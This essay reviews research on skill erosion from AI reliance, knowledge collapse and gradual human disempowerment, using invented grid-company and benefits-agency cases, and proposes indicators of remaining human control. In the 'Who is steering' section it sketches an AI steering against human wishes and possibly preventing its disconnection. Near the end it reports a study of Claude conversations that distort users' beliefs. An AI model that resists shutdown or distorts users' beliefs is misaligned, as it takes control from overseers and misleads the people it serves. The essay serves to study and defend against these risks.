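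Two identical firms can also end up behaving differently, with one free-riding on the other's training. In one example, the first firm involves its workers fully, while the second does not involve its workers at all and hires from the pool of people the first has trained. The second firm earns 7.732 per worker, and the first earns 7.465. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so the example is only weak evidence of how common free-riding would be with a reliable AI.

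Competition for staff probably protects grid skills less than it protects programming skills. A programmer can choose among many employers and may well ask what she will learn. A grid operator may have only one possible employer within commuting distance. In that case, her company doesn't have to offer her interesting work to keep her from leaving for a rival.

### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, consider a manager who decides how much of a worker's job to do with AI. The manager knows exactly how much skill the worker will lose. In their simplest case, the tool helps novices and experts equally, and with convenient units the worker's output is

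*S* + *αu* − *u*²

where *S* is her skill (1 at most), *u* is the share of her work that uses AI, and *α* is the benefit of the tool. The last term reflects diminishing returns, since people delegate the easiest tasks first. Her skill gradually moves towards 1 − *u*, so someone who uses AI for half of her work ends up with half of her potential skill.

Suppose *α* is 1. When an expert starts using the tool, her output rises from 1 to 1 + *u* − *u*². Once her skill has adjusted, her output is 1 − *u*², which is less than she produced without AI. A manager who cared only about the distant future would never adopt the tool, but one who discounts the future would. The table uses the paper's formula for the manager's best choice and the assumption that skill closes about a quarter of the remaining gap to its new level each year.

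| | Manager discounts the future by 10% a year | Manager discounts it by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12.5% | 31% |
| Output at first | 11% higher | 21% higher |
| Output in the long run | 1.6% lower | 10% lower |
| Output falls below its original level | After about 7 years | After about 4 years |
| Total value to someone who discounts by 10% | Gain of 16% of a year's output | Loss of 20% of a year's output |

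The manager who discounts by 10% reasonably accepts a small permanent loss in return for several good years. The impatient manager has put the worker in what Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. Over her whole career, the worker would have been better off if nobody had adopted the AI, but a manager who changed jobs after three years would have seen only the gain.

The trap can also arise with a patient manager if skill benefits the worker in ways the manager ignores, such as better job prospects elsewhere. When a tool's benefit depends less on expertise, workers' skill levels can permanently diverge, with experienced workers reaching their full potential and beginners losing whatever skill they had.

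The most questionable assumption is that using AI for half of a job eventually halves the worker's skill. The Polish endoscopists used AI for about half of their procedures, and nothing in the colonoscopy studies suggests that their detection rate was heading toward half its old level. If AI use reduced skill only a quarter as much as assumed, the tool in the table would raise output permanently under either manager. On the other hand, the model assumes that the AI never fails, so it leaves out the harm from having no fallback.

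### Nobody trains the successors

Caosun and Aral study one worker, but that worker might also have trained the next one. Catrinescu extends their model to a firm with senior and junior staff. AI first takes over codified tasks, which people can do from written instructions, and then spreads to tasks that depend on experience. Juniors used to learn on the codified tasks. In the model, they can become senior only by practising on work the AI doesn't cover, which shrinks every year.

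At first the firm needs fewer juniors. In every version of the model where their number has a low point, it comes in 2027. Later, AI lets juniors do tasks that once needed a senior, at about a third of the cost, and their share of the staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. The firm then has plenty of juniors but isn't turning enough of them into experts.

For several years the firm's output doesn't suffer. The shortage of seniors begins in 2032, and in the model, the lost work reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that AI doesn't cover falls much sooner and is down 41% by 2035. A company that watched only its output would see almost nothing wrong while it lost the people it would need in an unfamiliar emergency.

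These dates are not forecasts, because Catrinescu assumed the speed of adoption instead of deriving it, and she describes the rate at which AI absorbs experts' unwritten knowledge as the model's "least identified parameter". The order of events is more believable than the years. That order also gives a company another reason to assign difficult work to juniors, and Catrinescu would make the juniors answerable for that work too.

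Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's senior staff direct AI well because of judgement they developed over their careers, and that their successors may not get the chance to develop it. Bainbridge made a similar point about the first generation of monitors.

### Knowledge collapse

A whole society could make the same mistake with its shared knowledge. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled this in a 2026 working paper. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) explains and criticises their model.

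The model separates general knowledge, such as the principles of pathology, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Each makes the other more useful. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps her patient and adds a little to general medical knowledge, for example by discussing the case with colleagues. If an AI solves the case for her, the patient may do just as well, but the doctor adds nothing to general knowledge. As doctors make less effort, general knowledge is lost faster than they replace it. The AI's advice also gets worse, because it depends on the same knowledge.

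If effort falls far enough, society can settle in a state with very little general knowledge. More accurate AI therefore helps people up to a point, beyond which it can make them worse off. In the model, knowledge collapses only if effort is sufficiently elastic, meaning that people cut it sharply as AI improves. Popular summaries overstated this result as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. A 10% more accurate AI reduces effort by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.2, and by about 20% if it is 2. The working paper doesn't estimate the elasticity, which Kallel and El Louadi call "the pivotal unknown".

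The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. New questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Catrinescu reports that the site received more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026, though the decline had begun before language models. Programmers have mostly stopped asking in public, but they may still be reasoning just as hard in private chats and company documents, which researchers can't see.

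Kallel and El Louadi raise five objections to the model. It fixes the kinds of knowledge in advance, so it can't count new skills that AI creates. It assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. It leaves the elasticity unmeasured. Similar predictions about writing, printing and calculators were wrong. Finally, one of the proposed remedies is to limit the accuracy of AI, which no developer has reason to do voluntarily.

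The objection about AI's own contribution seems the strongest. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, has added much to what all biologists can use. If AI adds more than people stop adding, the stock grows instead of collapsing. The historical objection is weaker, as Kallel and El Louadi partly concede, because AI can do the reasoning that earlier tools left to people.

A utility can lose access to knowledge even if the total keeps growing. Suppose operators used to write up unusual faults and share them with other utilities, but now ask the AI instead. The AI's vendor may learn from all these conversations and know more about grids than anyone ever has. But the utilities would know less themselves and depend on the vendor for the rest.

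### How temporary dependence can become permanent

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) asks when a population that relies on AI would return to working without it. In his model, people working without AI earn an amount equal to their skill, which is at most 1, and people using AI earn a fixed amount, *b*. Skill grows with practice and shrinks with AI use. Each person occasionally looks at a randomly chosen peer who works the other way, and is more likely to switch if that peer earns more.

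If everyone is an expert, AI spreads only when *b* is above 1, because a lone user must earn more than the experts. If everyone uses AI, a person who gives it up starts with almost no skill and earns almost nothing. Independent work spreads only if she regains enough skill for her peers to copy her before she returns to AI. With Lambiotte's usual settings, this happens only when *b* is below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, both states are stable, so the population stays in whichever one it starts in. At a *b* of 0.6, a population of AI users would keep earning 0.6 each, although they could each earn 1 if they were all experts.

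A period of cheap AI can move a population from mostly independent work to mostly AI use. Lambiotte assumes here that people occasionally try the other way of working at random, which narrows the range of *b* with two stable states to between 0.48 and 0.82. He starts with mostly independent workers and a *b* of 0.6, raises *b* to 1.2 to represent cheaper AI, and later returns it to 0.6. People go back to working alone after a short boost, but most stay with AI if the boost lasts about 16 times as long as they typically wait between reconsidering their habits. That would be four months if they reconsider once a week, or four years if they reconsider once a quarter.

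The faster people forget, the more easily a population tips into dependence. At a *b* of 0.6, for example, the tipping point is 71% adoption when people forget slowly and 48% when they forget four times as fast. But the speed of forgetting doesn't affect the threshold for going back, which depends on how fast people relearn. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so people would give up AI while it was still worth about half as much as expert work.

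Recovery also depends on who has the skill. When 70% of people use AI, skill held by someone who works without AI contributes about three times as much to the population's recovery as the same amount held by an AI user, whose skill is fading. This favours the grid company's small, practised team over relying on everyone to remember a little.

People in this model never plan ahead, which is a major cause of the lock-in. At a *b* of 0.6, someone who gave up AI and persisted would be earning more than her peers after about five decision intervals. A company or government that could support people until then should be able to escape the lock-in, but a company that judges its managers on quarterly results might not.

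Other models also produce tipping points, but from different assumptions. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) includes both skill loss and an opposing effect, crowding, in which AI-assisted work loses value as everyone's output becomes alike. Crowding can keep people working independently, and according to the paper it should matter more for open-ended tasks than for closed ones. It would have little of this effect on grid operators, because balancing supply and demand is just as valuable when two control rooms do it in the same way.

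*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates how people's abilities change as AI improves. Human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80 on the paper's scale. It drops most steeply when AI capability is around 0.85, and has fallen to 0.162 by the time AI capability reaches 0.90. The precision is misleading, because the sharp drop comes from assumed values for factors such as social pressure to adopt AI and the share of tasks AI can do. Nobody knows how to place a real AI system on this scale, so a country can't use the model to work out how close it is to the sharp drop.

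The direction of the effect is also an assumption. In the model in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people who fall below a minimum level of capability keep declining, and everyone does once AI use passes a critical intensity. But AI reduces the growth of capability only if it replaces people's own exploration, and the effect reverses if AI encourages exploration. Jolakoski and colleagues' model likewise produces decline under some settings and improvement under others. Each model can produce a tipping point, but this is weak evidence that one exists, because the models' builders chose the feedback that creates it.

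The speed of relearning is probably the most important of the unmeasured quantities for infrastructure, and it may vary, though Lambiotte assumes it is constant. People relearn faster with a teacher. If the last instructors retired and relearning took four times as long, the threshold for going back would fall from about 0.3 to about 0.1. Operators would then keep relying on AI even if its value had fallen to a fifth of that of their own former expertise.

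## How dependence could become loss of control over society

Even if the invented grid company keeps a practised crew, rehearses without the AI and can relearn whatever its staff forget, the public could still lose its say over whose power goes off first in a shortage and who pays for new lines. Those are political decisions, and a skilled crew doesn't guarantee the public a say in them, because it will balance the grid for whoever is in charge.

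*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI ever seeks power and every system does roughly what its owner asks.

### The argument step by step

Institutions serve people partly because they need them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but also without trying, because institutions can do little without them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies have had to employ people and sell to them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think governments' need for people helped to bring about public schooling and wider political rights.

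AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other work. If AI could do nearly all mental work, people would have few other jobs to move to.

Competition rewards institutions that replace people with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues made this point about companies, and a country that keeps people involved in every decision may likewise fall behind in defence. People also have less reason to train for a job they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement.

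When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to correct what happens in others. Companies can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but it also gains leverage over citizens, who used to fund the state and now live on its payments.

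Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, because strikes, protests and votes no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of what society does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get land, energy and other necessities because AI systems outcompete them. The paper's most extreme claim, that this could lead to human extinction, depends on every earlier step holding.

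### A tax and benefits agency run by AI

In a hypothetical country, the tax and benefits agency has 20,000 staff and pays 4 million households. Over ten years, it hands most of the work to an AI and cuts its staff to 1,000. As a precaution, 300 of the remaining staff form a fallback team that runs the essential payments without the AI for one week every year.

| What changes | Where the fallback team helps | Where it doesn't |
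|---|---|---|
| The AI decides claims and checks tax returns | It keeps payments going in an outage and can recognise wrong decisions | It can't look at each of 4 million households |
| Taxes on AI companies replace most taxes on wages | It can collect the new taxes by hand | It can't make the government need its citizens' earnings |
| Ministers adopt stricter rules that the AI drafted | It can explain to a court or parliament what the rules do | It has to apply them |
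| AI companies lobby for lower taxes and smaller benefits | It can estimate what the cuts would cost each household | It can't give households as much influence as the companies |
| Voters elect a government that promises to undo the cuts | It can run the agency while the government replaces the AI | It can't replace the revenue if the companies threaten to leave |

Suppose the stricter rules stop payments to anyone who misses an appointment. When 20,000 officials ran the agency, some would have ignored the rule for a claimant who was in hospital, and others would have complained to a newspaper. If they had gone on strike, tax collection would have stopped within days. The AI applies the rule to everyone from the first day. The fallback team could switch the AI off and run the agency itself, but the team would still have to stop the same payments. A strike by the team would disrupt nothing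 until the AI next broke down.

The fallback team has preserved the officials' technical skill but not their political influence, which they had because there were many of them and the government needed them every day. Voters have political influence even if they cannot calculate a tax bill, because they can vote a government out.

People still need skills to have influence, because somebody has to notice what the AI is doing, and a new government needs people who can run the agency differently. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes a cycle in which institutions come to see human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more, until people can no longer contest decisions. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to lose general abilities too, such as critical thinking and even caring for one another.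 Sahoo goes too far in calling contestation impossible by the end of this cycle, because a few hundred experts could tell millions of voters what a rule does, as long as the experts are free to speak and the voters can act on what they learn.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Human officials don't always protect the public. In the Dutch benefits scandal, few seem to have used their discretion to stop the false accusations. The correction came late and through politics, with the Dutch government resigning over the affair in 2021. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions today are aligned well enough with people for the gradual disempowerment argument to work. If they aren't, people have less influence to lose, but they are also less able to notice the loss and respond.

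Oil-dependent countries are the nearest thing to a test, because their governments rely less on taxing their citizens. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), mineral-rich economies typically have wide disparities in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the possible AI version of this pattern "the intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, draws the same comparison but wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudi citizens are much better off than that but can't vote out their rulers, so the country is a better illustration of relative disempowerment.

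Norway is the usual counterexample, since it has remained a democracy and saves its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests strong institutions can survive a government's windfall. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, and even the least democratic oil states need human police, so none of these countries is evidence of what happens when a state needs almost nobody.

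### Will AI replace people, and will competition force it to?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because companies have to turn new capabilities into products, reorganise their work around them and satisfy regulators. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects "over decades" and says of human labour that everything will change yet mostly stay the same. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the two discuss the writer Derek Thompson's observation that US growth was average and unemployment below 5%, as one would expect with an ordinary general-purpose technology.

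*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a slow start doesn't show that AI will stay like earlier technologies. A slow pace is also consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about gradual change, but it gives people longer to notice problems and pass laws while they still have leverage.

This leverage depends more on how hard people are to replace than on how much of the work they do. If AI does 95% of the agency's work but only people can approve tax demands, a strike will still stop the revenue. But a strike will achieve very little if AI does 60% of the work and could do the rest for slightly more money. Ordinary employment figures don't show how easily the remaining workers could be replaced.

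The claim about competition is also weaker for governments than for companies. A company that keeps too many people may go bankrupt, but the invented agency has no rival to take its claimants. It could keep 5,000 officials if voters were willing to pay them. Kulveit and colleagues point to other pressures on governments, such as tight budgets, rivalry between countries and the appeal of staff who never object to an order. A country can resist these more easily than a company can resist bankruptcy, although rivalry in defence may be almost as hard to resist.

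### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, as if the public would do nothing. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. American film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

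Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party controls companies more tightly. He therefore expects many different futures, some with open conflict, rather than one smooth, worldwide decline.

Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, but they think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it grew. They also think countries that gave up some of AI's benefits to protect their citizens' influence could end up weaker than countries that didn't. Resistance also has a mixed history, since Jedlička accepts that the loom-breakers' direct impact was short-lived.

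Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it doesn't settle who would win. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts, so people who resist early will probably do better than those who wait until they are easy to replace. Jedlička says that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest, and that suppressed unrest might strengthen the people in power. He doesn't specify when resistance succeeds, which is the main thing we would need to know to choose between the two accounts.

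### Votes, laws and property

Pensioners do little paid work, yet they keep their property and politicians compete for their votes. If rights don't depend on labour, people could stop working and still control society.

The usual explanation for why pensioners keep their rights without working is that their society still needs other people's work. Nearly every worker expects to grow old, and most pensioners have relatives who work. Groups without such protection have often lost their rights or never had them. For example, laws denied property to enslaved people and married women. These cases show that legal rights can depend on who has power, but not that people must lose their rights if work disappears.

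Property might protect people if they owned enough of the AI economy. Suppose ordinary households and the other owners of AI companies start with equal wealth, and that the households' wealth grows by 3% a year and the other owners' by 10%. After 30 years, the households are 2.4 times as rich, but their share of the total has fallen from 50% to 12%, and they have much less influence over decisions. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A large public fund that owned shares in the fastest-growing companies would protect people better, provided that citizens controlled it.

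Some people would accept the "peaceful" disempowerment described in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, in which humans lose relative wealth and authority but keep their legal rights and live alongside AIs without violence. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on how much people value being in charge for its own sake and how safe their rights would be once they weren't in charge.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is pessimistic about voting, arguing that democracies already fail to restrain private economic power. But democracies have taxed, regulated and broken up powerful companies, though less often than many voters would like.

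A harder problem for the defenders of voting is that someone has to carry out the election result. If a defeated president refuses to leave, enforcing the result depends on whether officials, police and soldiers obey him. *Automation and political power*, another LessWrong post, points out that states have always depended physically on the cooperation of their people, and that rulers with an automated economy could repress them with impunity. But automated police could in principle refuse any order that a court had forbidden. Much depends on whom the systems obey, which people can decide before they install them. Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring Congress's approval before the US government deploys AI for certain high-risk purposes.

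### Who is steering

People could lose control of the invented agency in three quite different ways.

| Outcome | At the agency | Why stopping is expensive | What the fallback team adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can steer | Ministers, companies and voters all dislike the result, but none of them can change it alone | Whoever stops first pays while rivals carry on | It makes going first cheaper |
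| A few people can steer | A small group of ministers and AI owners decides who gets paid | The group can cut off anyone who resists | Very little, if it works for the group |
| An AI steers against human wishes | The AI directs money towards ends that nobody chose | People lose its services, perhaps while it resists them | It can keep households paid after a shutdown |

Society can end up with nobody in control because countries fail to coordinate. For example, replacing an AI system might cost a country 1% of its income if its neighbours did the same, but 3% if it acted alone and companies moved away. Voters who would accept 1% might refuse 3%. As the economy comes to depend more on AI, the cost of acting alone might rise to 10%, and even politicians who agree that the system is harmful would wait for one another to act.

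When a few people can steer the AI, they have no wish to stop it, and most of the harm falls on everyone else. A household that lives on the agency's payments risks its food and rent by joining a protest. In this case, a good fallback team could strengthen the rulers, who would no longer have to worry about the AI breaking down or its supplier withdrawing it. The public would gain more from independent courts, a free press and officials who can refuse an order without losing their livelihoods.

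An AI that steers against human wishes is closer to the older fear of machines escaping control, but dependence could make it much harder to deal with. If shutting it down would leave 4 million households without money for six weeks, ministers might want near-certain proof that the AI had gone wrong before they acted. Ministers could act on a reasonable suspicion if the fallback team could restore payments in two days. The team is most valuable in this case because the people with formal control want to stop the AI and need only a way to manage without it. The team would not be enough if the AI could also prevent people from disconnecting it.

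A remedy for one of these outcomes can cause another. Emergency powers to shut down any AI would help against a system that nobody wants, but they would also give a few officials control over services everyone depends on. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn against interventions that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden those who aren't directly responsible, and bypass ordinary democratic processes. They fear that each new technology would bring demands for more such powers. They prefer resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They were writing mainly about misuse such as cyberattacks, but a fallback team is also a form of resilience that requires no emergency powers.

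### What would count as evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. They call the loss permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Even if each of the five steps above is likely, all five together may not be. If each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is about 33%, and if each has a 60% chance, it is about 8%. Nobody has measured these chances, and they may rise together if the steps reinforce one another. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and goes extinct as a result at 50%, but this is his personal judgement.

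Evidence about individuals supports only a small part of the argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how using language models can distort people's view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. According to the study, deferring to an AI isn't necessarily harmful, and gradual disempowerment would be more permanent and structural than the effects of a conversation. These individual effects could be linked to gradual disempowerment if teams of people and AI produced work that fit human values poorly but outcompeted other people's work.

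The hypothesis would gain support if governments that came to rely on taxing AI companies then became less responsive to voters than similar governments that still relied on taxing wages. It would also gain support if strikes and court rulings changed fewer decisions after an agency automated its work, or if newly elected governments repeatedly failed to change automated systems they had promised to change. Researchers would have to check why those governments failed, since governments also break promises for reasons unrelated to AI.

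The claim that dependence on AI could lead to loss of control over society would lose support if countries automated much of their administration and voters could still change its rules as quickly as before. It would also lose support if countries that limited AI to protect their citizens' influence did not fall behind, or if governments drew tax revenue from AI and democratic institutions remained as strong as Norway's.

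The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that a state can still stop one of the most powerful AI companies. But customers had hardly begun to depend on the model, and officials gave the order without asking voters. Suspending a system that had paid benefits to 4 million households for ten years would be a much better test of public control. A country could try a small version of that test now by letting an elected council in one region change a benefit rule against the AI supplier's advice, then checking whether the payments change.

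## Measuring dependence and remaining human control

An elected council could test whether the public still controls an automated benefits agency by changing a benefit rule and checking whether the agency applies the change. Companies and governments more often track output, cost and uptime (the share of time a service works), all of which can improve while people lose the ability to run the service.

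### Why good results can hide the loss

Suppose the invented grid company's AI is available 99.9% of the time, and the staff can keep up 90% of normal supply when it fails. The average customer then loses the equivalent of 53 minutes of electricity a year. Five years later, the AI is available 99.99% of the time, but the staff can keep up only 60% of supply without it. The customer now loses only 21 minutes a year. But if the AI fails for a week, the customer will lose the equivalent of 67 hours, compared with 17 when the staff could keep up 90% of supply.

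Output is a misleading measure of dependence because it combines what people and the AI contribute. Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors in the same experiment. According to Catrinescu, the tutor without safeguards raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. The other tutor, which withheld solutions and made students do their own working, raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. Because practice scores rose with both tutors, they could not show which one did harm.

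A company's costs can fall because it has stopped training people. In Catrinescu's simulated firm, the yearly wage bill is 21% lower by 2035, but the unaided practice needed to turn a junior into a senior has risen from 4.9 to 9.0 years. In another version, the firm gives juniors some difficult work to do unaided and keeps almost as many seniors as it needs until 2050. It saves 23% on wages, so the wage bill barely distinguishes the two firms. The firm that trains its juniors looks worse on output, losing 4.1% in 2035 compared with 1.5% for the other firm. These results come from a model, but a real manager comparing the two firms' accounts could easily copy the wrong one.

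### Indicators for people

Unaided performance is how well a person or team does a task with the AI switched off. At the grid company, operators would take an unannounced simulator test. The company should report how many pass, because a good average score can hide a few operators who would lose control of the grid within minutes. It should keep some scenarios secret and reuse them in later years with different operators. If the whole test changed every year, nobody could tell whether operators had improved or the test had become easier.

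Managers can raise the pass rate without improving anyone's skill by testing only their best people, setting every scenario in mild weather, or taking weak operators off the list. An outsider could prevent most of this by drawing names and scenarios at random.

A company can check whether a supervisor can judge the AI's work by counting both the wrong orders and the correct orders she rejects. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as accepting wrong outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. Because this definition describes behaviour, a company can't measure overreliance by asking supervisors how much they trust the AI. A supervisor may distrust the AI and still approve its orders to save time.

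Most of the data will have to come from planted errors. A company could inflate its results by choosing errors that anyone would notice, such as an order to shut down every power station at once. Copying real mistakes from other companies would make the test fairer.

The test should also let a supervisor say that she can't tell whether an order is right and ask for help. Catrinescu summarises five experiments with 3,132 people in which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro found that AI advice almost stopped people from saying "I don't know". In one experiment, the share who withheld judgement fell from 35% to 1%. When the researchers didn't pay people for accuracy, those with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, yet their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong, so people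 would do better in ordinary use. But the experiments show why a company shouldn't judge its staff's skill by their confidence.

### Indicators for organisations

The time to take over runs from the moment the AI goes wrong until the crew reaches the minimum service. If the company starts timing only when the supervisor declares a failure, it leaves out the time she took to notice, which may be the longest part. A manager who knows a drill is coming can also shorten the measured time by having the reserve crew wait in the next room, so the drills should be unannounced.

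The share of service that staff can sustain without AI depends on the season and how long they have to sustain it. A crew that can maintain 90% of supply for an hour in May might manage only 60% for a week in January. During a drill, the company also has to check that the AI is completely off. If the crew still uses the AI's demand forecasts, the drill tests only how well they cope with less AI.

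Catrinescu proposes a measure called frontier capacity to track senior staff's time on work that AI cannot do. It is the number of senior staff multiplied by the share of the firm's work that AI doesn't cover. A firm with ten seniors and AI that covers half of its work has a frontier capacity of 5. If three seniors leave and the AI comes to cover 60% of the work, this falls to 2.8. Part of that fall is due to the AI improving, so the firm should also report how many seniors it has and how many hours they spend on work the AI cannot do. It can take the hours from a sample of shift logs, although staff may describe routine work as difficult if managers reward difficult work. Counting the hours that seniors work without the AI would be easier but misleading, because they may also use it on difficult problems.

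Catrinescu calculates rebuild time from the skill of the current juniors:

*T* = (1/*κ*) × ln[(1 − *S*) / (1 − *M*)]

Here *S* is the juniors' average skill, *M* is the minimum skill of a senior, full skill is 1, and *κ* is how fast unaided practice closes the gap to full skill. If *κ* is 0.2 a year and *M* is 0.9, juniors with an average skill of 0.7 would need about 5.5 years, and juniors with an average of 0.4 would need about 9. The formula covers only practice, so it gives a minimum rebuild time. If the company checks the answer by training a few newcomers, it should choose them at random, since the most talented recruits would make rebuild time look too short.

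According to Catrinescu, firms don't currently compute frontier capacity or rebuild time. She cites no survey, so there may be exceptions.

### Indicators for whole sectors

A regulator can measure supplier concentration by the share of customers who depend on the largest AI supplier. If three suppliers' systems serve 40%, 30% and 30% of a country's electricity customers, that share is 40%. But if the first two suppliers use the same model, a flaw in it could affect 70% of customers. If all three use the same cloud company, its failure could affect all customers. The regulator therefore has to ask about the supplier, the model and the data centres separately. A utility may not know the answers, and a supplier can disguise a shared model by selling it under another name.

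Ibrahim and colleagues also warn of weaknesses shared across organisations in critical sectors. A regulator could look for these by testing each supplier's AI on the same 1,000 unusual situations. If two systems each failed in 50 situations and their failures were independent, they would fail together in about two or three. If they failed together in 40, the second system would be a poor backup for the first, even though it came from a different supplier.

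Incident reports provide some data on overreliance across sectors. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database from 2015 to 2025, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose as more people used AI. But the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so a sector may have no reports because its supervisors are excellent or because they are very inattentive.

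Training intake is the number of beginners who start learning the work each year. If a sector loses 100 operators a year and 60% of trainees qualify, it needs about 167 new trainees a year to avoid shrinking. What trainees practise also matters. IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff, but with less coding and more customer-facing work. A count of new jobs would show a large improvement even if fewer beginners learned to code without AI. Catrinescu suggests examining the difficulty of the tasks in entry-level job advertisements. A regulator could also ask companies how many hours their beginners spend on difficult work without AI.

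### Indicators for society

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political measures of human influence. The table lists the main ones and one way each could mislead.

| Area | Proposed measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Ordinary accounts would show most of it as company profit |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | A director can sign whatever the AI recommends |
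| Economy | Spending by AI without supervision | A company can count a monthly glance at the accounts as supervision |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by people | People can put their names on an AI's work |
| Culture | How common and how deep relationships with AI are | People may hide them, and some may be harmless |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | A short law can leave the details to an AI |
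| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security | Officials may use AI without recording it |
| Politics | Whether democratic processes still change outcomes | Governments also break promises for other reasons |

The most informative of these measures seems to be whether democratic processes still change outcomes, because it tests human control directly. AI could write most of a country's laws while voters still decided what the laws should do. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track AI's part in lobbying. GDP itself won't reveal relative disempowerment, since the economy could appear to thrive as people lose influence.

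The measures of health and mental ability that Critch and Krueger proposed, such as literacy and working memory, would reveal a general decline in human abilities but not the loss of a specialised skill. For example, a country could have excellent literacy even if nobody there could restart its power grid. Critch and Krueger also noted that most research on how the internet and media affect health was observational, which makes it hard to identify causes or choose a policy.

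International school tests have the same difficulty. The average mathematics score across OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022. *The enrichment paradox* fits a model of skill loss to scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as its measure of reliance on technology. The paper acknowledges that the pandemic, curriculum changes and other trends may have contributed to the decline. The series also ends in the year ChatGPT was released, so it can't show how language models have affected pupils' mathematics.

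### The study of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* measured one kind of lost control by using Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers looked for conversations that might give a user false beliefs, replace her moral judgement, or lead her to act against her own values. They call this risk situational disempowerment potential. For example, some users sent people messages that Claude had written, but later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

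Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. The researchers saw signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people wouldn't return to the chat to report regret. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs.

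Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The researchers classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, particularly from about June 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but the rise was gradual, and a change in who chose to leave ratings could also explain it. Users rated these conversations more positively than average, so customer satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people remain in control.

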